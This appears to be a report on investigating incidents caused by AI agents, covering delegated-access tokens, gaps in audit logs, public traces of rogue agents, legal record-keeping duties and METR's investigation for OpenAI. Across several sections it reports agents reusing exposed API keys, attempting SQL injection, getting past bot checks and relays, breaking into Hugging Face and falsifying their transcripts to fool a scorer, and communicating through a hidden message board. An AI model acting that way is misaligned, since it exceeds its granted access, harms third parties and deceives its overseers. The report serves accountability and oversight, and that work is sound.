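A replay also cannot explain why a model has a tendency. To investigate this, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had more training in accepting legitimate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the version with more training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left some of this training out of Mythos 5, partly because it seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers the omission a mistake. It still has not found a single root cause. A deployer could not run this comparison, because it requires training the model again.

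## What stays hidden when an agent acts for a user

Investigators need a transcript to search or replay a run, but the services an agent uses don't have one. Suppose an outside supplier hosts the customer database in the invented case. At 02:14:52 the supplier's log records a valid login by an employee and an export of 48,210 rows, which her account had permission to make. The supplier knows nothing about ticket 4471, the nightly schedule or the support agent, so if a regulator asked who took the data, it would name the employee.

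### Borrowed sessions and delegated access

Delegated access is permission for an agent to act in a system with a user's authority. In the simplest form, the agent uses the user's password or logged-in browser session, and the system treats the agent as the user. Other forms identify both the user and the agent.

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your account. The app gets an access token instead of your password. The token comes from an authorization server, which decides what the app may do. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an OAuth extension called token exchange, which lets software trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it before AI agents were common, but token exchange suits them well.

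With token exchange, the support agent could get access to the database in four steps:

1. The harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the employee.
2. It also sends an actor token, which represents the agent.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token for the database.
4. The harness presents the new token to the database, which can read both names from it.

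The new token identifies the employee in its subject field and the agent in a field called the actor claim. If the agent passes work to a subagent, the subagent can exchange the token again, and the server can record the first agent inside the new token's actor claim.

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation | Delegation through a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Employee | Employee | Employee |
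| Actor ("act") | Absent | Support agent | Export subagent |
| Earlier actor, inside "act" | Absent | Absent | Support agent |

The first column shows what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, in which the service can't distinguish the agent from the employee. This happens if the harness leaves out the optional actor token. Even if the harness sends one, the authorization server might not issue a token that names both parties. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that name only the employee.

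The actor claim also doesn't help investigators unless the database copies it into its log. Even then, it identifies who acted but doesn't show what the employee wanted. A token that names her and the support agent shows that she delegated some of her authority to the agent, but she may have meant for the agent to look up only one customer at a time. The token's scope field could have limited the agent to such lookups, and the export would then have failed.

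Services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so a mistake in the part of the chain that lists them could go unnoticed until an investigator relies on it. The standard also doesn't tie the agent's new token closely to the employee's original one, so if responders cancel the original, the agent's token may keep working until it expires.

### How far standards and products have got

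Several IETF drafts try to fill the gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent, across different kinds of token, an agent acting for a person, or to show whether an actor is a person or software. That version of the draft was set to expire on November 1, 2026.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that token exchange permits a list of earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking it from one exchange to the next. The paper proposes six versions of the list. Some show the receiving service every actor, while others show it a selection or only the current one. An investigator would prefer the full list, but a company may not want to show an outside supplier how its internal systems fit together.

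Microsoft gives each managed agent its own directory identity, with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score, according to *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026). The monitoring covers agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, other companies' agents built with Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit, and coding and desktop agents on devices. Customers may need an extra licence for this monitoring.

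Some agents built in Copilot Studio can have their own Microsoft 365 account, with limited access to Teams and Outlook (Heil, 2026, *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport*). If the support agent had had an account like this, its name would have appeared in the database log, and nobody would have needed to ask the employee where she was that night.

When an agent uses its own account, logs can hide the person it is acting for. If 40 employees can give the same agent tasks, the mail server's log will show that the agent sent a message but not who asked for it. The company would have to get the requester's name from the harness. A token with an actor claim helps here because it contains the names of both the requester and the agent.

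### Who holds which evidence

Even with perfect tokens, the evidence about one action is spread over at least five parties.

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they wanted; their conversation with the agent; their browser history | What happened on other people's servers |
| Employer | The account's permissions; device and network logs; the inventory | Activity on personal devices and accounts |
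| Harness supplier | Instructions, tool calls and approvals, if the harness runs on its servers | What the affected systems did afterwards |
| Model developer | Prompts, outputs and full reasoning, for as long as it keeps them | The person behind the deployer's account; effects on other systems |
| Receiving service | The login, the requests and the data it sent or received | The instructions, the reasoning and often the fact that an agent was involved |

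In the customer-list leak, only the employee and the harness's records can show whether she asked for the export. The model's developer may have the full reasoning, unless a zero-retention contract stopped it from keeping any.

The company can centralise its own records and buy some of the harness supplier's, but the file-sharing site may refuse to release anything without a court order. Even if all five parties cooperated, their records might not share an identifier. The site has a record of the upload and a network address, and the developer has a response identifier, so someone has to match them by time.

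A central log store therefore holds only the records that one organisation could obtain. Investigators should list the parties that haven't supplied their records, just as they should list the stores that don't respond to a federated search.

### Where an employer's records stop

#### Personal devices

An employee may run an agent on her own laptop and connect it to her work email. The mail server records the login, but any transcript the agent saved is on her laptop. Her employer can ask for it but usually can't take it, since the laptop also contains her personal files. She might also have already deleted the transcript to free up space.

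The company can refuse logins from devices it doesn't manage. This solves the problem for the company's own systems, though it inconveniences staff somewhat. It doesn't help if she forwards the messages to a private account first.

#### Browser agents in a logged-in session

After someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request. An agent that controls the browser sends the same cookie from the same machine and network address. It never requests a token from an authorization server, so there is no actor claim to identify the agent.

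The site may detect that someone is filling in forms unusually fast, but this is weak evidence of an agent, because people also use password managers and automatic form-fillers. Telling the agent's commands from the employee's can be nearly as hard on her own machine.

For sensitive actions, the site could require a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. The log would then contain good evidence that a person was present, but not that they had read what they were approving. People who get ten such requests a day tend to stop reading them.

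An agent may use a valid credential that belongs to someone unconnected with it. Fortune reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that OpenAI's agents searched the web for exposed API keys (credentials that let software access an account) and reused them. A service that found one of those keys in its log would contact the key's owner, who might never have used an agent.

#### Agents inside bought software

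When an agent comes as part of a product, the customer depends on the supplier to record what the agent does. That record can be incomplete, as Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log was.

When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log should contain a record of the interaction that lists the file. An investigator can tell this record apart from that of a person opening the file directly. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause this by wording a request in a certain way, and that it could also happen by accident. Korman came across it while producing log entries to test a product.

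Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would be out on August 17. Microsoft declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. By Korman's account, the company said that it issues CVE numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. It also told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

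Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for an ordinary flaw, where the danger ends once the software is fixed, but it works poorly for a flaw in a log, because the fix doesn't restore details missing from old entries. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 still needs to know that a file name's absence from the log doesn't prove the file wasn't accessed.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a test, run after the fix, of the kind of request that had caused the gap. The audit record now listed the files Copilot had read. This was one test by one customer, but it was independent of both Microsoft and Pistachio.

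Nobody has published a figure for how many records lack file names. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that there were no reports of direct harm. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because anyone harmed would have needed the missing entries to discover it.

#### Suppliers that expose few logs

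Even a working log may omit the text an investigator most wants to read. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's general audit log, by design, contains metadata but not the text of prompts or answers, just as it omits the body of an email.

Customers can capture the text of prompts and responses separately in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. But *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes entries that show the user, time, app and files without the prompt. The customer may not have set up a policy to collect the text, or the investigator may lack the separate permission to read it. Purview displays no prompts or responses for users without a mailbox in Microsoft's cloud.

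These causes need different responses. An administrator can grant a missing permission during an investigation, but a collection policy switched on today won't recover last month's prompts. Bertram recommends sending a harmless test prompt and checking whether it appears. A company should do this for each agent product it buys, before an incident occurs.

#### Encrypted content

Some messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. If an agent sends a customer's details through such an app, the company that runs the app may know which accounts were in contact and when, but not what the message contained.

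The agent has to handle the readable text, so the harness can record it, and that record may be the only copy an investigator can get. Keeping this copy also weakens the protection that users chose the app for. It affects the person at the other end too, who may not know that an agent is reading the text.

#### Consequences outside the organisation

An agent's operator sees what the agent sent but rarely what happened next. AISI's technical paper on its July incident, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". AISI was right to qualify the claim, because its transcripts of every run couldn't show whether somebody had copied the malicious code from GitHub before the maintainer refused it.

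### What outsiders can infer from public traces

People outside an organisation see some effects of an agent's actions and have to work out the rest. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has published several investigations of this kind since September 2026.

The security service urlquery.net opens a web address for anyone who submits one and can publish the result. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of scans that appear to come from agents using the service to reach sites they couldn't open directly.

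The web addresses alone, without a transcript, were enough to reconstruct some tasks. On March 6, an agent was looking for Thai statistics on drug enforcement. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program in a web address for urlquery's browser to run. The order of the requests shows the agent getting around one obstacle after another.

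Transluce's follow-up study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), used records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests through the archive for school statistics from the US Department of Education. One request contained a crude, unsuccessful attempt at SQL injection, an attack that inserts a command into a database query.

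In this case, Cable and colleagues could identify the likely task almost exactly. The year, measure and four states in the requests matched a question about counsellors and race-related bullying in schools from DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. So the agents were probably answering a test question and had no instruction to hack anything. But in the 40 seconds before the attempt, they also sent odd values such as 0, −1 and 999, and Cable and colleagues could not determine why without the reasoning traces.

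It is harder to establish who ran the agents. More than 10,000 of the requests, about one in twenty, had a tag beginning with "oai". This points to OpenAI, but anyone can add such a tag or run a public test. The table shows how far investigators got in attributing other cases, including those in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an index that also lists work by volunteers.

| Target or task | What the traces showed | Model or operator |
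|---|---|---|
| Data USA; Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Attempted hacks after ordinary requests failed | Linked to agents that OpenAI has acknowledged |
| University of New Mexico's digital library | Attempted hacks | No direct link to those agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 899 requests, 13 of them with attack code | Similar to OpenAI's agents, but not confidently attributed |
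| Sites used in public benchmark runs | Attempts to get past bot checks | Models from MiniMax, Zhipu (GLM) and xAI (Grok) |
| Historical newspapers | Searches of five archives through urlquery | Unknown |
| A recording by the pianist Erroll Garner | In one case, code split across 42 web addresses | Unknown |

The links to OpenAI in the first row are based on targets, tactics and timing shared with a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. This evidence is decent, but it depends on OpenAI's confirmation. Another developer's agents could leave similar traces if they took the same test in the same month.

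In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) tried questioning agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from the Chinese map service Amap. They put hidden text on their own website inviting the agents to write to them. When they asked one agent which model it was, it said only that it was an automated research agent. It later wrote that it was running in a Tencent sandbox, which matched technical evidence the researchers had collected separately.

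Some of the agents called themselves Claude, and Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. The sandbox evidence is much better than the agents' own statements, but it identifies the machines without settling which model was running on them or who gave it the task.

Public traces are also poor evidence that an attack failed. None of the hacking attempts Transluce found seems to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues caution that agents could have used private scans or other routes. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public data about the same activity and found that agents had accessed staging environments, where developers test a site before release. Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

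Only the developer could resolve most of these doubts, and it may choose not to. When reporters asked OpenAI how many sites its agents had used to communicate, the company did not directly address the question, according to Satter and Seetharaman. Public databases of AI incidents don't provide the missing information either. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases depend on voluntary reports and usually omit sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning.

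### Asking agents to identify themselves

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if agents identified their operators to websites. Web crawlers have long identified themselves with a line of text in each request that names the software, but anyone can copy that line, so a site can't rely on it.

A newer approach uses digital signatures. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is working on a scheme in which an operator publishes a public key and signs each of its agents' requests with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone with the operator's private key, and the site can log the operator's name. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose would also identify which run of the agent sent the request.

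Signatures would help most when the operator is honest and its agent misbehaves. With a signature, the Department of Education could have called the operator on June 17. Instead, Transluce told the department about the attempted hack on September 25, 100 days later. The department replied that it had seen no impact on its services.

An operator that doesn't want to be found won't sign its agent's requests, and a site can't tell from a missing signature that a request came from an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. To refuse all unsigned traffic, a site would have to make every human visitor prove who they are. Honest operators may also be tempted to stop signing if sites block or charge signed agents.

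Relays can also hide an agent's operator from websites. When an agent asks Arquivo.pt to fetch a page, the archive sends the request to the site, so any signature by the agent's operator reaches the site only if the archive passes it on. A browser agent in a logged-in session might not sign its requests at all, since they come from the user's own browser.

The signing should happen in a gateway that the agent can't control. Letting agents fill in their own identity would be unwise, because OpenAI's agents made up names for themselves and the Amap agents may have been wrong about which model they were. Even a gateway fails if the agent finds another way onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did. Voluntary signatures are useful because they make the honest cases quick to resolve, but they will be missing in many of the hardest cases.

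### When an agent's log describes a person

A complete log of an assistant that reads someone's email, manages their calendar and browses the web for them would also record much of that person's life. It may contain a question about a medical test, a draft of a resignation letter the user never sent, and messages from friends who don't know that a company is storing what they wrote.

Employers in many places are allowed to read work email when they have a good reason, but agent transcripts should be treated differently because they reveal more. People write emails knowing that someone else will read them, whereas they think aloud with an assistant, and the transcript preserves what they decided not to send. If employees knew that a manager could search these transcripts, they might move to agents on their own devices, where the company has no log.

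According to Splunk, Microsoft gives this reason for keeping prompts out of its general audit log, along with the danger that an intruder could read them through an administrator's account. Companies also have a self-interested reason to keep few records. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that a record of Copilot opening a file, even briefly, could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand that file.

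Four measures reduce the intrusion, and each takes something from an investigation.

A redaction filter can replace names, account numbers and other personal details before the harness stores the transcript. If it always uses the same code for the same customer, investigators can still follow that customer through the log. But redaction can also remove evidence. In ticket 4471 the important detail was a link, and a filter that strips web addresses would have deleted the file's destination. Tokens can hide names too. Jones and colleagues suggest that some tokens should identify the user only by a pseudonym. The receiving service would then need the issuer's help to find out who the user is.

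**Separate keys.** The company can encrypt transcripts so that no single person can open them. For instance, the security team might hold one key and an employee representative the other. This prevents casual snooping but slows the response. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable on a Saturday night, both are reachable 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With three keyholders, any two of whom can open the log, the figure rises to about 97%:

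3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

Under **access on cause**, investigators have to name an incident and get someone else's agreement before they can open a transcript. This suits the customer-list leak, where the company has a complaint and a date. It would prevent broad searches for unnoticed incidents, like the search that let Anthropic find its models' break-ins. A company could let a classifier read everything and show people only the runs it flags. Employees might reasonably object that this is still monitoring, and every false alarm would expose an innocent conversation.

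If the company deletes ordinary content after a week by default, there is less to misuse or steal. Keeping runs with sensitive actions for longer would preserve the record of the customer-list export, but probably not the record of an earlier, harmless-looking run in which someone planted a false instruction in the agent's memory.

For a personal assistant, separate keys and access only for cause seem the best combination, because they leave the evidence intact and restrict who can see it. Companies should tell employees about the arrangement in advance and record every time someone opens a transcript.

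The objection is much weaker for the support agent, because its transcripts contain hardly anything about the employee who set it up. But because she lent the agent her account, its database queries are mixed with hers, and investigators have to go through her queries to find out what the agent did.

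## Legal duties to keep records and outside access to them

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that makes companies record what their AI agents do. Existing duties apply to particular uses of AI, to the largest developers or to government agencies. In the customer-list leak, no AI-specific law would have required the company to keep the support agent's transcripts.

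| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Agents outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | December 2027 or August 2028, under a delay agreed in 2026 | Most coding, customer service and office agents |
| EU AI Act, incidents involving general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | August 2025 | Agents built on lesser models |
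| California's SB 53, incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Agents built on smaller models |
| New York's RAISE Act, incidents | Large developers of such models | January 2027 | The same |
| Federal inventory of AI uses | Most US federal agencies | Already in force | Private companies' agents |
| Federal event logging | US federal agencies | Already in force | Private companies' agents |

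### The EU's AI Act

High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or marks exams, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

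The article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or credentials. It sets detailed log requirements only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants could argue that a much less detailed log complies.

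Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer whose agent runs entirely on a supplier's servers may control none. Six months would have been long enough for the false police tip, which took 81 days to reach the Philadelphia police, but far too short for an intrusion discovered after 18 months.

For most high-risk uses, these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they agreed to postpone it from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

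Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less time for the worst cases. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule would stop a company from quietly replacing a faulty model, but it does not preserve logs that expired before anyone noticed the incident.

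Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use those models for. Developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could claim this exemption for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on its unreleased research model. The rest ran on a public model, however, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

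The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, matters more for the customer-list leak. If the customers live in the EU, the company must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also document the facts, the effects and its response. However, it would write that account after the event, and the regulation doesn't list the agent records it would need to make the account accurate.

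### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or from loss of control of a model
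- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last item might apply, and even that is doubtful. The agents did try to falsify their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. A break-in at another company that involved stolen credentials and hundreds of agents may therefore not count as a critical safety incident.

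An incident report under SB 53 contains the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An investigator would learn that something happened and whom to ask. The law does not require the developer to keep transcripts. Its five-year retention rule applies to the unredacted versions of safety documents that the developer publishes with redactions.

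New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to file a report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power doesn't capture what makes agents risky, and that autonomy, tools and the setting where an agent works would be better criteria. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June of a computer worm that ran on publicly available models and adapted its strategy as it spread. Because the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's machines, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to everyone in the supply chain.

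They also warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. When a deadline starts at discovery, a company that never searches its transcripts discovers nothing and owes no report. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, when it went back through old runs. If it had not looked, a 15-day or 72-hour deadline would never have started.

### US federal agencies

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish most of the list. It exempts the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. Each entry describes a use, such as "answers questions about benefits", and could cover one agent or thousands. An investigator who found a credential in a log could not look it up in this list.

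The budget office's 2026 logging memorandum comes closer to investigators' needs. In August CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a Logging Reference Architecture to help civilian agencies comply. According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), agencies must be able to search logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. The budget office's previous standard, from 2021, required 12 months of active storage and 18 more in cold storage. The shorter periods save money, but if an agency discovers an intrusion 18 months after it happened, the requirement to keep the relevant logs will have expired six months earlier.

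CISA judges a log by whether people can use it in an incident. A source can be fully connected and still useless because its data arrives late, lacks detail or has unreliable timestamps. CISA also wants agencies to treat an AI system's output as derived data, keep its link to the original record, and store enough information for someone to reproduce or challenge it. That rule would have been appropriate for METR's investigation, which relied on error-prone AI analysts. But the federal rules concern computer systems in general, and an agency could probably meet them without keeping an agent's prompts or reasoning.

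Voluntary guidance is more specific. The law firm Reed Smith describes interagency guidance on AI agents, which suggests combining the logs of individual agents into one readable log for the whole system that includes reasoning traces and tool use.

### Who may see the records

A duty to keep a log does not give an injured person a right to read it. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, national authorities can demand the logs of a high-risk system from its provider. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation, but this right does not cover the log itself. In California, incident reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law.

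An injured company in the United States can sue and ask the court to order the other side to hand over its records. Parties must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and federal courts can penalise those who don't. But the injured company can get records this way only if it knows whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until July 20, and by then a log kept for only one week would already have lost its entries from the start of the attack.

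Business partners can use contracts to fill some of the gap. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, advises companies to check whether their existing logs let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. It suggests using the results when they negotiate contracts, insurance and suppliers' security requirements. A deployer could ask a supplier for a minimum retention period and a deadline for handing over logs, but an outsider whose website an agent attacks has no contract in which to ask for these terms.

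### The October guidance and its critics

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices that are the most direct federal advice on agents that act beyond their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say they may also suit deployers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the sandboxes in which companies test models.

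The document lists "collect, retain, and analyze evidence" as one practice and checking and securing the monitors as another. It recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which would give investigators a record outside the harness. It also recommends that companies map the hidden places where agents could store things or communicate. OpenAI's message board was one such place. The preparations it lists include inventories of assets and risks in general, so a company could follow that advice without listing each agent.

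The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They want companies to set criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. If OpenAI had given a severity score to the message board its staff noticed in May, the June alert might have reached people who already knew what it meant.

The practices include coordinating with affected third parties, and the preparations include a channel for them to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

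That criticism is partly justified. The guidance is voluntary, so a company in Hugging Face's position can't use it to demand a notice, a log or a deadline. People harmed by an agent that an attacker hijacked are worse off, because the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes such cases. In the agencies' defence, they wrote the document for the organisations that run the agents, and a working reporting channel would help victims. But advice for victims would have to assume that they usually have only a few log entries and don't know who sent the requests.

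The guidance also recommends independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to preserve disks and trace intruders, but they probably have less experience reading a model's reasoning, which was most of METR's task. A serious incident may therefore need both kinds of organisation.

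### The terms of METR's investigation

METR had set out its own view of how incidents should be investigated on July 28, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour, which training had reinforced it, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts.

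OpenAI gave METR and Redwood part of that access.

| What METR proposed | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board's entries |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; training was out of scope |
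| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI chose the dates, telling METR that the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the package repository and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

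METR took no payment apart from free API credits. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the arrangement. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, although METR's private report had more than 100, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and it wrote that, except where noted, the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

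Critics say this should not be called an independent investigation, because OpenAI set the limits, could remove text, and could decline to invite METR again if it disliked the result. METR had anticipated part of this objection, writing that it was "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It nevertheless stands by its substantive conclusions and argues that the exercise set a strong precedent.

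METR deserves credit for its candour, but that candour confirms that the critics have identified a real pressure. The report's findings about OpenAI's agents are still damning, so it is not a public relations exercise. The limits on scope seem more damaging than the redactions. Readers can see where METR marked a redaction, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge what an investigation of May, or of the days after July 13, would have found.

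### How aviation investigators get evidence

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator that certifies aircraft. It decides what to investigate, and a company cannot limit its investigations to certain dates or questions.

As soon as an aircraft accident happens, the operator must notify the NTSB and preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders and the maintenance records until the board takes custody or releases them. It must also keep its internal documents about the accident. The board can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas, which federal courts enforce. METR had no such powers in the OpenAI investigation and could only ask for evidence.

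The NTSB makes manufacturers and airlines parties to an investigation because it needs their engineers, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, since a manufacturer may help examine a part it designed. Investigators of AI incidents would similarly depend on the developer, because few outsiders understand its training systems.

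By law, the NTSB can't publish cockpit voice recordings, though it can release relevant parts of the transcript. Parties to a damages suit can't use the board's accident report, including its conclusions about cause, as evidence. These limits make it easier for companies and pilots to cooperate with investigations.

Compulsory powers such as subpoenas cannot recover records that were erased or never created. They could not recover what the container resets erased from OpenAI's transcripts, for example. Investigators had the same problem after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so later sound replaced the recording of the accident. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. The NTSB also asked Boeing for the paperwork on the panel's removal at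 the factory, but Boeing had never created any.

The comparison is limited because serious airline accidents are rare and the evidence from one usually fits in a hangar, whereas OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. A board for AI incidents could not investigate every unauthorised form submission, so it would need a severity threshold, and somebody would have to report the lesser cases in enough detail for the board to choose which to investigate. Johnson links to a report on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

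### Whether retention and access should be compulsory

The best argument for legally requiring records and outside access is that the party with the best evidence often has the most to lose from it. A developer can currently choose a short retention period, decide whether to invite outside investigators, and limit the questions they may answer. Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps full records and publishes its incidents may look less safe than a rival that does neither. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. It would also help people who are harmed by a company's agent but have no contract with the company.

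Most companies could store their agents' records cheaply, but searching a large archive costs far more, as OpenAI's review has shown. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to broad access than to retention. A law could require companies to keep a wide range of records but to search them only after a specific report or a serious incident. It should probably require less of a small firm with one support agent than of a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents in parallel.

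Reasoning traces can reveal legitimate trade secrets, such as how a company trained a model, and a competitor would learn a good deal from 1,300 of them. That is a good reason to restrict publication, but not to keep investigators from reading the traces. Aviation investigators routinely read confidential designs and publish only what they need to support their findings. Investigators of AI incidents would need similar secrecy rules and strong security, since their copies of the transcripts could also contain working credentials and attack methods.

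Privacy is a harder problem because a law that made every company keep every transcript for two years would preserve millions of people's private conversations, most of them of little use to investigators. A duty limited to metadata, sensitive actions and the runs around them would preserve less private data, although it would lose some evidence of slow attacks. Access to the records should require a named incident and approval from someone outside the investigation, such as a judge.

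Legal compulsion could also make companies less open. If every invitation to METR might lead to a subpoena, a developer may stop inviting outsiders, route its inquiries through lawyers or write less down. METR's remark about future invitations shows that investigators already worry about losing them under the voluntary system. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't need invitations, so the greater danger is that a company stops looking for incidents or stops recording what it finds.

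Aviation deals with part of that problem by rewarding people who come forward. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for a developer that finds an incident in its own transcripts, preserves them and promptly tells those affected. Matias and Zhang propose making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. Neither reduced penalties nor easier reporting would persuade a company that wants to hide an incident, so the law would still need to penalize companies that fail to preserve records.
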